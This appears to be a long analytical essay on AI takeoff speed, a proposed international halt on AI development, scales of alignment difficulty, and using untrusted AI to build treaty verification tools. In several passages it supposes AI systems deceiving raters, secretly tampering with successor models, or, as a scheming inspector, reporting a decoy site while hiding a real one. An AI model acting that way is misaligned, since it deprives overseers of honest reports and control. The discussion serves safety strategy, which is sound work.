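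Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks AI 2027 greatly exaggerates what AI can do in real work. He compares the scenario with OpenAI and Google figures on how long the research tasks are that their models complete inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, AI 2027 implies tasks more than 110 times as long as either company reports. That is a serious error for a forecast in which AI soon runs the research by itself, although AI that needs a lot of supervision could still double the pace of research.

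### How AI speeds up AI research

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three steps. First, better AI does more and better research. Second, that research adds to total research effort, which also depends on computing power for experiments. Third, the extra effort produces better AI. He asks whether this loop would keep getting faster once AI did all the research, even without more chips.

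Whether AI progress accelerates depends on whether research effort grows faster than the effort needed for each new doubling of AI capability. Suppose that each doubling multiplies the research effort by *g*, and that each new doubling takes *d* times as much effort as the last. Each doubling then takes *d*/*g* times as long as the one before. If *g* is 2 and *d* is 1.8, each takes 10% less time and progress accelerates. If *d* is 2.2, each takes 10% longer and progress slows, even though AI is doing all the work.

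Diminishing returns make *d* larger, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. A shortage of computing power makes *g* smaller, because a company can copy its AI researchers much faster than it can build data centres for their experiments. In AI 2027, Agent-4's 300,000 copies, each working at 50 times human speed, do as much thinking as 15 million people, but they speed up progress only about 50-fold because they have to share limited computing power.

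Davidson thinks the findings at Anthropic rule out the strictest view of this bottleneck, that extra labour hardly helps unless computing power grows equally fast. Labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress. But computing power could still become the bottleneck later, and some new algorithms may work only in larger training runs than a company can yet afford. He considers an accelerating loop somewhat more likely than before, but says it "could go either way". Even without such a loop, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, which he thinks is already more than people could handle.

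### A model of the takeoff

The AI Futures Model, which AI Futures Project uses for its forecasts, quantifies the loop. It tracks effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more of the coding and gets better "research taste", the skill of choosing informative experiments. Both speed up the discovery of better algorithms, which raises effective compute again. The forecasters give each uncertain parameter a range of values and run the model many times.

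In November Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs in which AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold. In the median run, a superhuman AI researcher, which a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI, arrives in February 2027. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May 2026, the date moved later, because the loop had to be growing more slowly than in most of the runs they had kept. A simpler calculation, which extends the recent growth in research taste in a straight line, gives July or September 2027. The forecasters themselves give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

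Few of the model's earlier runs matched the present, and the forecasters can't confidently explain why. Choosing only the runs that match one new estimate makes the results depend heavily on that estimate. If the true acceleration is at the bottom of METR's range, the earlier forecasts weren't far off.

### Three measurements of the current pace

METR also measures time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. To measure this, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed human experts on a large set of mostly software tasks and then had AI models try them. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached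 up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. A model with a 27-hour horizon may need far less than 27 hours to do the work.

The results of these tasks are easy to check. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise finds the acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can mark the answers and companies can train on the results. Alignment research includes a lot of programming, but it also requires much of the kind of judgement that the models did badly on. AI Futures Project adds that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace human programmers, or whether any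 finite one would be enough.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before the company trains it to follow instructions or solve problems. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's figures, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed them for METR. The data cover 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

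AI may not have caused the change. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. If so, the steep part of the curve is mostly catching up and won't last.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to write code and solve problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that such indices show no break in the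 trend like the one in OpenAI's loss data. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

Anthropic has a more direct measure of the loop. In September 2026 it estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It based these figures on its own models' ratings. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the work Claude took over first was probably the easiest to hand over.

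AI's share of the work also doesn't measure how much it speeds the work up. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, the company would finish in 74% of the time, or only 1.35 times as fast. For AI to account for most of a doubling in speed, it must also speed up much of the work that people still lead.

### How long the window might be

Suppose AI becomes very useful for safety work when its time horizon reaches 40 hours, a working week, and too dangerous to use under human control at 2,000 hours, a working year. Nobody knows where either threshold is. Going from the first to the second is a 50-fold increase, or about 5.6 doublings.

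| Assumption | Length of the window |
|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 3.6 months | 20 months |
| The first takes 3.6 months and each later one is 10% shorter | 16 months |
| Progress is three times as fast throughout | under 7 months |

Public models, with a horizon of 27 hours, would reach the start of this window in about two months. The modest acceleration in the second row shortens it by only four months, because there isn't time for many doublings. If the doubling time kept shrinking, the horizon would become infinite after 36 months, so something would have to stop the acceleration before then.

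The length of the window depends as much on the end point as on the pace. If AI becomes too dangerous at 200 hours, the window lasts only eight months even without acceleration, compared with 29 months if the threshold is 10,000 hours.

If Naam's criticism is right, the window would open later but be no shorter. He finds that the horizons extrapolated for current models are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's own work. If that ratio stayed the same, AI would need five more doublings to reach 40 hours of real work, so the window would open about 18 months later and last just as long. But he also finds that the gap is growing, which would mean that real-world horizons are doubling more slowly and that the window would be longer as well as later.

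### What a short window does to each plan

People negotiate treaties and check AI research at human speed, so a fast takeoff makes both harder. Suppose a treaty takes 12 months to negotiate, and a team needs three months to check each major piece of AI research. In a 20-month window, governments could agree on a treaty and the team could check six pieces of research. In a seven-month window, governments would not finish the treaty and the team could check only two pieces. If the AIs produced the same amount of research in both cases, the team would check a third as much of it in the shorter window.

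In AI 2027 the window is even shorter. Each copy of Agent-4 does a year of work every week, while OpenBrain has about ten alignment researchers on the project before the slowdown. Older AIs can run experiments for them, but the researchers can't rely on those AIs to tell a good solution from one that only looks good.

A short window affects the two plans differently. Governments can negotiate before the window opens, so a government that expects a short one has a reason to start early. A company can do less in advance because nobody can check research that an AI hasn't done yet, though the company can practise checking on weaker models. If time runs out, two checks are still better than none, while a half-negotiated treaty may be worth very little.

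Some kinds of restraint are also quick. OpenBrain's committee slows the company down with a single vote. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors could get a good view of AI companies just by reading the logs and messages the companies already keep, perhaps using AI to search them. If that is right, the slow part is getting politicians to agree. In AI 2027, China makes overtures in August 2027, and in the race ending it offers large concessions in November. American leaders refuse because they think they are winning, not because events move too fast for a deal. Another year might have changed their minds, or they might have gone on thinking they were ahead.

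A fast takeoff also gives a company more to lose by slowing down alone, and gives its rivals more reason to fear being left behind. When AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, a rival two months behind has AI with about two-thirds of the leader's time horizon. When progress is three times as fast, the same two-month gap leaves the rival with less than a third.

A slow takeoff gives people more time to negotiate and to check. It also gives rivals more time to steal or copy the leading models, so the leader could have more competitors to persuade.

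### When to spend a limited delay

Carlsmith would consider saving a limited delay for the sweet spot, where AI can do a lot of safety work but can't yet take over. A three-month pause adds about 15% to a 20-month window and more than 40% to a seven-month one, so a pause of fixed length matters more when takeoff is fast. During the pause, the company could shift computing power from building stronger models to safety research.

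A fast takeoff also strengthens his doubt that the sweet spot will last long enough to matter. He worries that even with enough time, people may fail to get useful work out of the AIs. Pausing there is also frightening, because the precautions around the AIs may be all that stops them from taking over. The AIs could also greatly speed up capabilities research if someone broke the pause and used them for it.

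To stop at the right point, a company has to know when it has reached it. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated one model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom. That is a difference of 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the recent pace, which is nearly two-thirds of the illustrative window. METR has since added longer tasks, which should help, but a company that plans to stop late in the window could easily overshoot.

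In AI 2027, OpenBrain advances its AI too far and discovers the problem only after Agent-4 has taken over much of the company's daily work, including cybersecurity. To recover, it returns to older models and builds Safer-1 from one of them, losing the lead it might have used to pause earlier. A more careful company could stop sooner and increase capability in small steps, testing each new model before training the next. But for part of the delay, its AIs would be less useful for safety work.

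## MIRI's proposed ban and the scales of alignment difficulty

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want a worldwide halt to AI development before AI can automate AI research, even though only weaker AIs could then help with safety. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., November 2025) proposes a treaty that could maintain this halt for decades. It starts from the claim that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction, which comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It adds that even a 10% chance of this would justify a halt. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a short version of the proposal, still calls catastrophe the most likely outcome.

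### What the agreement would ban

The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits both the computing power used to train AI and the research that makes training more efficient. Scher and colleagues measure training in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that a chip performs:

- Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need the coalition's approval, and inspectors would monitor it.
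- Training with fewer than 10²² operations would be free of controls.

The upper limit is low. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two freely downloadable models from 2025, each took four or five times as much training as it allows. People could keep using existing models, and the coalition would make exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more computing power in one place than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, together they would reach the lower limit in a week and the upper limit in about two years.

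Better algorithms would undermine these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After three years at that rate, one H100 could do the work that once took 27. Single inventions can also bring sudden jumps, as when the transformer, a new design, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. Scher and colleagues don't want governments to end up monitoring home computers, so they would reluctantly ban research into more capable general AI. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for governments to keep track of through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

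The halt has no fixed end date. The conditions for lifting it might include a record of solving alignment problems over several years, a consensus that the field's methods would work on superintelligence, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. They prefer an agreement that can last a long time but that governments could end early.

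Scher and colleagues concede that under a halt the world would go without useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would lose money. They also concede that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but they think the current race is more likely to lead to tyranny, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. They chose to let existing chips survive, so a country that broke the agreement might need little time to build something dangerous. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen that time to a decade or more.

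### The beliefs behind a long halt

Many people who fear an AI takeover would still prefer a shorter or later pause. The treaty makes more sense to someone who shares several beliefs with Scher and colleagues, who think alignment is probably very difficult and that nobody can yet be confident of a solution. They also think nobody can predict when AI will become dangerous, so governments that plan to pause later may wait too long. They expect AI to make possible at least one technology, perhaps a biological weapon, that society can't handle just by adapting because it is too hard to defend against.

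They also doubt that AI can be relied on to do the alignment research. A commenter on *New report*, the post that announced the treaty, compares people who want a shutdown with people who want a controlled takeoff, where development continues slowly under supervision. Sceptics of a controlled takeoff tend to think that any AI able to do the hard parts of safety research will already be too dangerous to trust.

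The halt has become harder to design since 2025. Scher and colleagues wanted development to stop before AI could do much AI research, because after that governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. Anthropic estimates that Claude was already leading about a quarter of the company's AI research by August 2026, so an agreement signed now would probably need some of the more intrusive controls that Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid.

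### Making people smarter first

In their conditions for lifting the halt, Scher and colleagues assume that alignment research continues during it. According to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Yudkowsky and Soares would first use the time to make people smarter. In their book, they hope for researchers so much smarter than today's geniuses that they never believe a plan will work when it won't.

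Enhanced humans might have human values from the start, whereas developers have to instil values in an AI. But people also seek power, and Carlsmith points out that people much smarter than everyone else, with somewhat different values, might be dangerous for much the same reasons as AI.

He expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade. Scientists would have to find a method and use it on people, who would then have to do the alignment research at the speed of human thought. Yudkowsky wants a treatment for adults because he thinks there isn't time to raise enhanced children.

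Whole brain emulation, running a detailed copy of someone's brain on a computer, would remove some of these delays, because emulations could be copied and run faster. Carlsmith thinks the technology is far off, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it, so a much larger effort could make a big difference.

AI could speed up both kinds of enhancement, but Carlsmith expects emulation to take longer than automated alignment research because emulation requires slow biological experiments. Yudkowsky has said that using a very smart AI to find a biological treatment would probably be fatal too. If he's right, people would have to do most of the biology themselves, and the halt would have to be longer.

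### Three scales of difficulty

How long a halt the world needs depends on how hard alignment is. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control an AI that is broadly smarter than people, so nobody should build one. The paper also mentions a "near-pessimistic" scenario, in which the right response might be to halt AI progress while safety research continues.

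A few months later, Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, compared the difficulty of alignment with that of other projects. His scale starts at trivial, rises through building a steam engine, landing people on the Moon in the Apollo programme and solving P versus NP, and ends at impossible. P versus NP is a famous question in computer science about whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

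Martin (2023), in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, ranked the possibilities by the techniques that would be enough to align a powerful AI:

| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Sensible instructions, with no special safety training |
| 2 | Training on people's ratings of the AI's behaviour |
| 3 | The same training, with AI ratings to cover unusual cases |
| 4 | Oversight methods for work that people can't check unaided |
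| 5 | Better oversight methods, developed with AI research help |
| 6 | Oversight that also examines the AI's internal processes |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but contained AIs, to learn why they go wrong |
| 8 | A theory worked out in advance, because experiments come too late or are too dangerous |
| 9 | A replacement for deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI |
| 10 | Nothing |

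From level 4, an AI may learn to deceive the people who rate it. From level 8, a sudden, large increase in its capabilities makes the earlier methods stop working. Martin placed the methods in use in 2023 between levels 2 and 3.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, disputed the order. He thinks training on human ratings rewards an AI for fooling the raters, so plain instructions might work in some worlds where this training fails. Martin accepted that a more advanced method can be worse than a simpler one if neither is good enough. Another reader doubted that people could usefully rank problems they hadn't yet observed, and said biologists would learn little from guessing how hard each disease was to cure. Martin replied that such a ranking could still be useful in a military triage tent.

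### Where the scales don't match

Anthropic's scenarios describe whether safety research can succeed, Olah's scale compares the overall effort, and Martin's levels describe the kind of method required. Martin also counts a method as good enough if it can align an AI that then reduces the remaining danger, for instance by doing alignment research. Alignment could therefore be at level 5 on his scale even if aligning superintelligence is as hard for people as solving P versus NP, as long as a lab can align an AI that does alignment research well.

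Extremely hard but solvable problems, such as those at levels 8 and 9, don't fit well into Anthropic's three main scenarios either. In the intermediate scenario, focused work will succeed, and in the pessimistic one, no amount of work will. Only the near-pessimistic scenario allows for something like MIRI's proposal.

Olah's scale is also a poor guide to how long a pause should last, because a problem it ranks as easier can take much longer if few people work on it. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle 71 years later. The Apollo programme, with hundreds of thousands of workers and a vast budget, put people on the Moon about eight years after President Kennedy set the goal.

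Cugnot is said to have crashed his steam vehicle into a wall, and steam engineering continued to develop afterwards. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* warns that people may not get a chance to learn from such a mistake with superintelligence. A reader replied that if people have to succeed the first time, alignment is already harder than the steam engine. This disagreement may be only about the label, not the danger. *How hard a problem is alignment?* therefore starts by working out how hard a problem each of Olah's labels describes.

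When Olah made his comparison, P versus NP had been open for about 50 years, which suggested a problem that might not be solved in the lifetime of anyone working on it. The comparison is now a weaker guide to how long a solution might take. In 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry on its own, as MIRI noted on its website, and AI settled many other long-standing problems that year.

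But mathematicians or a computer can check a proof, whoever wrote it, while nobody has an equivalent check for a plan to make superintelligence safe. AI's success in mathematics is a reason to expect that problems needing a lot of hard thinking will cause less delay, but it is much weaker evidence about problems where people can't recognise the right answer.

### From difficulty to strategy

The scales roughly line up with four strategies:

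| Difficulty | Anthropic | Olah | Martin | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Optimistic | Trivial or steam engine | 1–3 | Neither delay nor handoff is urgent |
| Intermediate | Intermediate | Apollo | 4–7 | Automated research with some delay |
| Very hard | Near-pessimistic | P versus NP | 8–9 | A long delay or human enhancement |
| Impossible | Pessimistic | Impossible | 10 | Never build superintelligence |

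Even if alignment is easy, a careless company could fail at it, for instance by skipping safety work to beat a rival. Martin would put more effort into misuse and other social dangers if alignment were easy, since it would need less.

Nobody knows which row is right. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, thinks most current models are pretty well aligned. Leike, in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, calls this alignment "on easy mode", because the models aren't really superhuman. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists. It said developers should assume they may be in a pessimistic scenario until they have enough evidence that they aren't.

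### When more time helps

Harder alignment is not necessarily a reason to wait longer. Waiting helps only if people can use the time, and a harder problem can make that less likely.

Suppose today's alignment researchers do one unit of work a year, and the field is ten times as large during a 20-year halt. It would then do 200 units of work. If alignment requires 20 units, two years are enough. If it requires 150, the work takes 15 years, so success depends on a long halt. If it requires 5,000, the halt provides only 4% of the work, and people need another source of labour. If AIs made the field 25 times as productive, it could finish the work in the same 20 years. When alignment is hard because it requires a lot of work, extreme difficulty can be a stronger argument for AI labour or enhanced humans than for delay alone.

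AI labour helps less if the hard part is judging the work. Suppose AIs produce 1,000 alignment proposals, one of which would work. Reviewers always approve the good one, but they also approve 1% of the bad ones. They approve about 11 proposals in total, so a lab that picks one of these at random has a 9% chance of picking the right one. Ten times as many proposals of the same quality wouldn't improve those odds. If the reviewers approved only 0.1% of the bad ones, the chance would rise to about 50%.

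*How difficult is AI alignment?*, a 2024 follow-up to Martin's scale, suggests that doing the research and checking it both take more resources at higher levels. Good scores on honesty tests may be enough at the lower levels, but at the higher ones even long, realistic simulations combined with scans of an AI's internal processes may give false reassurance.

People can judge a method better when they have time to see whether it keeps working, which is one reason to ask for a record over several years, as Scher and colleagues do. But a halt limits which AIs researchers can study. Anthropic argued in 2023 that many of the most serious problems might appear only in AIs close to human level. If so, researchers might learn little about those problems from a long record of success with weaker models. Carlsmith's greenlighting would let researchers test their methods on stronger models, at the risk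 of creating a dangerous one.

A long delay also requires the agreement behind it to last. If an agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has about a 60% chance of lasting ten years, a 36% chance of lasting 20, and an 8% chance of lasting 50. This is a serious problem for a plan that relies on human enhancement, and a worse one for a plan never to build superintelligence, which requires the agreement to last indefinitely.

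Progress in algorithms may also limit how long a halt can last. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A ban would probably slow this progress, since fewer people would work on it, and with less computing power. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could prevent disaster for at least a few years, but he doubts it could for decades.

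He also thinks the first few years would be the most valuable, because researchers would solve the easier problems first. Bostrom's timing model is an attempt to determine whether each further year would do more good than harm.

### Whether an alignment MVP is the easier route

Carlsmith used to judge the difficulty of alignment by asking how hard it would be to build an aligned superintelligence with only human labour. He now thinks that was the wrong question, because people could first build an alignment MVP.

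An MVP would be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, and it wouldn't make the remaining work harder. If people could do all the alignment research themselves, they could also do it with help from AIs that are at least as good at it. Carlsmith concludes that the MVP route is feasible whenever the human-only route is.

The argument covers what people could achieve but not how dangerous each attempt would be. During a halt, people can abandon a bad theory before building anything. To get an MVP, they have to build an AI about as capable as top experts, and they might wrongly conclude that it is safe. Carlsmith partly agrees. He thinks that if the world could hold back for as long as it liked, it would probably make sense to go as far as possible with the labour people trust most, which might be human for some time. Even then, he thinks the first goal might well be an MVP.

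Scher and colleagues grant that automated alignment research might work, but they call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble". Early AIs may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while stronger ones would be more dangerous. The AIs would also have to be aligned already, or people would have to get good work out of misaligned ones, and Scher and colleagues think both are unlikely. Yudkowsky adds that alignment research would require AIs to understand human psychology, computer security and how AI can go wrong, all of which would also help them take over.

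In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI able to solve a problem that troubles the best human researchers would be smart enough to be dangerous. AI has now solved such problems in mathematics without taking over, which is some evidence against the general claim. However, an AI can be dangerous without having taken over, and alignment requires more knowledge of people and of AI than mathematics does. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that people have no reliable answers about alignment to train an AI on, and no way to check whether its proposals are safe.

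Carlsmith is more hopeful because he thinks most of the research needed to build an MVP consists of experiments, which people judge fairly well. He worries more about conceptual work. Yudkowsky has pointed out that people spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, even though both were honest. AIs might make equally complicated arguments and also lie.

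That example is also a problem for a ban. If people can't settle arguments between honest experts, the consensus that Scher and colleagues want before lifting the halt may never form. This is the best reason for Yudkowsky and Soares to want smarter humans, who might be better judges as well as better researchers. But everyone else would still have to decide whether to believe them.

### Working only on a ban

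Carlsmith supports serious work on international restraint, but he objects to putting nearly all effort into a ban and giving up on aligning AI. That would make sense for someone very confident that humanity can survive only with a ban lasting decades. He doesn't think anyone should be that confident, because technical work could matter with or without a ban. It could also reveal how hard alignment is, and so help persuade governments to stop.

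The MIRI treaty would let researchers study existing models, but it is meant to stop development before anyone builds an AI capable of automating AI research. An alignment MVP could probably do much of that research, so the treaty would probably rule out the AI that Carlsmith wants to build. He would use a pause partly to build and run automated alignment researchers. He also thinks a permanent ban isn't realistic, so people will eventually need a way to build superintelligence safely.

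Technical work can also do harm. Martin notes that a method too weak to align powerful AI may still make AI more useful and hide signs of misalignment, so people who think alignment is very hard have a reason to avoid weaker methods. But if a ban meant to last 20 years collapsed after five, alignment researchers could at least apply what they had learned, while a programme to enhance humans might not yet have enhanced anyone.

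## AI-built verification tools and trust in an AI's motives

An agreement like MIRI's needs inspectors, and AI could build or run many of the tools they would use. One argument for using AI to restrain AI development before using it for alignment research is that people can test these tools. Engineers can try to break a lock on a chip, even if an AI designed it. They can't test conceptual alignment research this way, so relying on it requires more trust in the AI. If this argument is right, governments could use AI to help enforce a slowdown before anyone knows whether the AI's motives are good.

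### Jobs for AI in verification

The alignment roadmap that Greenblatt co-wrote lists several verification jobs for AI, and Carlsmith has a similar list. Four of the jobs would help to police a treaty:

- AI could design tamper-resistant mechanisms for chips. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests building regulatory controls directly into AI chips. A chip might refuse to work in a large cluster without a licence, for instance, even if its owner opened it up and tried to disable the control.
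- AI could devise ways to check that a company ran the computation it declared. A company can save copies of its model at regular intervals during training. Inspectors can then rerun the training between two copies and see whether they get the same result, allowing for small rounding differences.
- AI could read a data centre's confidential records and report only whether the site complies, a single yes or no.
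- AI could look for hidden projects, for example by comparing satellite images with records of chip sales and electricity use.

Inspectors can check a training run by rerunning randomly chosen parts of it. Suppose a company divides a run into 1,000 stretches and lies about ten of them. If inspectors rerun 100 stretches at random, they have about a 65% chance of catching at least one lie, and if they rerun 300, about 97%. This works only for computation that the company has declared, so inspectors also need to know how many chips it has.

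### The argument from checkability

Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can check the equations, or find out whether the people who wrote it are good physicists. Most people do some of both. When alignment researchers read a colleague's paper, they usually have reason to believe the colleague was trying to get it right. They have less reason to believe this of an AI, so they need to check its paper more carefully.

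The argument for using AI on restraint first then goes like this:

1. People can judge a verification tool mainly by testing the tool itself. They can attack a chip, rerun a calculation, or plant a violation for an AI inspector to find.
2. If they find a flaw, they can fix or reject the tool without knowing whether the AI made a mistake or sabotaged it.
3. Alignment research includes conceptual work that people can't test like this, so they have to rely more on the AI's motives.
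4. People can therefore safely use AI for verification before they can use it for all of alignment research.

Carlsmith supports part of this. He worries less about people's ability to evaluate AI work on cybersecurity or on-chip monitoring than about their ability to evaluate conceptual alignment research.

He sorts research into three kinds, according to how people evaluate it. Some fields have a measurable score, such as how well a model predicts text. In what he calls normal science, such as biology, people also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. They have a good record of reaching agreement, because they can run further experiments and check each other's mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, futurism and some kinds of political debate, they can only think and argue, and they never get to see the answer.

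Alignment research includes all three kinds. A lab can measure how often a model cheats on its tasks, run experiments to find out why, and argue about whether a fix would still work on a superintelligence. Carlsmith regards much of the field as normal science.

Restraint also includes all three, since political debate is on his list of conceptual work. Engineers can measure how many false declarations a checking method catches, but nobody can test by experiment whether a government should have accused its rival of cheating. The MIRI treaty has rules of both types. Inspectors can count the operations in a training run, but they would have to argue about whether a paper on a new algorithm is banned research.

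### Six tasks compared

When people give work to an AI they don't trust, they need to know how well they can check the work, how much damage a hidden flaw could do, and how much power the AI needs for the job. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Task | Checkability | Harm from a hidden flaw | Power given to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint: design a chip lock | High, because rival teams can attack it | Very high, because millions of chips may share it | Low |
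| Restraint: inspect a data centre and report yes or no | Medium, because people can plant violations | High, because a real violation may go unnoticed | High, including access to secret records |
| Restraint: advise a government on when to accuse a rival | Low | Very high | High, through influence on the government |
| Alignment: test ways to catch a deceptive model | Fairly high, because others can repeat the experiments | High, because a lab may trust a bad detector | Medium |
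| Alignment: argue that a method will work on superintelligence | Low | Very high | Low until people act on the argument |
| Alignment: train the AI's successor | Medium, because tests can miss hidden aims | Very high | Very high |

Designing a chip lock is a much better first job for an untrusted AI than training a successor. The roadmap ranks secret tampering with future models as the most serious danger before a handoff, and an AI that only designs locks has little chance to do that. But testing deception detectors is also a fairly good first job, while advising a government is a bad one. A lab or government would do better to choose tasks by how well it can check them than to put all restraint work first.

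The two sides may still differ in how much uncheckable work they need from AI. Diplomats could keep making a treaty's political decisions themselves, but alignment researchers may not be able to do all the conceptual work themselves, especially in a hurry. If Carlsmith is right that building an alignment MVP takes mostly experiments, most of the alignment work up to that point is about as checkable as the better restraint tasks, though he expects safe superintelligence to require more conceptual work.

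He also expects AI to make conceptual work easier to check. Once AIs can do experimental alignment research, they can run many experiments on ways of helping people judge hard arguments, such as splitting an argument into small parts or having AIs debate it. Nobody knows how difficult an argument these methods can handle. For example, a huge team of untrained online workers probably couldn't judge a new result in string theory, even one small piece at a time.

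When an AI searches for hidden projects, inspectors can check its answer only if it reports finding one, because they can then visit the site. If it reports that a country has no secret data centres, they have no particular place to look. A government could test the AI by hiding a data centre of its own, but a scheming AI might report the decoy and keep quiet about a real site. Human experts can't easily settle the question themselves. The *AI 2040* team had differing intuitions about covert projects, and *additional research for plan a* describes their remaining uncertainty as substantial.

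Another, more ordinary obstacle is that AIs do best on tasks for which developers have plenty of examples and put a lot of effort into training, as Carlsmith points out. He is worried about alignment, which is a young field, but AI treaty verification is younger. Companies can make money from AI that does research, but few customers want a chip that restricts them, and nobody has a large collection of real violations to train an AI inspector on.

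### Proofs that nobody has to read

Formal verification is the best-developed way to check software without trusting whoever wrote it. It starts with a specification, an exact statement of what a program must do. A person or an AI writes a proof that the program meets the specification for every allowed input, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and make the AI try again. He would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review it.

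Formally proving security properties of software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a software verification company, in which Claude proved such properties for 123 open-source libraries (packages of code that other programs reuse). The project began with existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of random or damaged inputs to see whether it fails. Fuzz tests cover only the inputs tried, but Claude proved that the programs would exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check, for any input under 64 megabytes.

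The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where the tests feed data into the libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks, and the core of the Rocq proof system checked the results. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof. Reading them all at 1,000 lines an hour, 2,000 hours a year, would take 90 years. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed and prepared fixes for them.

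This is good evidence for the argument from checkability. If an AI wrote the software for a treaty inspection, two governments could each check the proof of its correctness with their own proof checker, without having to trust the AI's motives. They would still have to agree on what the software should do.

Verification may take less human work than it used to. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a project in which people define once how to generate specifications for a whole class of tasks, and machines then check each piece of AI work. The project translated material from Rocq into Lean, another proof language, and Theorem reports a 350-fold speed-up over manual verification. Translation suits this method because every result has to match an original. Inspectors dealing with different data centres and methods of cheating may not find one rule that covers them all.

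### What a proof leaves out

A program can meet its specification and still be useless. An inspection program that answered "compliant" for every site could be proved never to crash. It would still have a logic bug, because it would break the unstated rules for how it should behave. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

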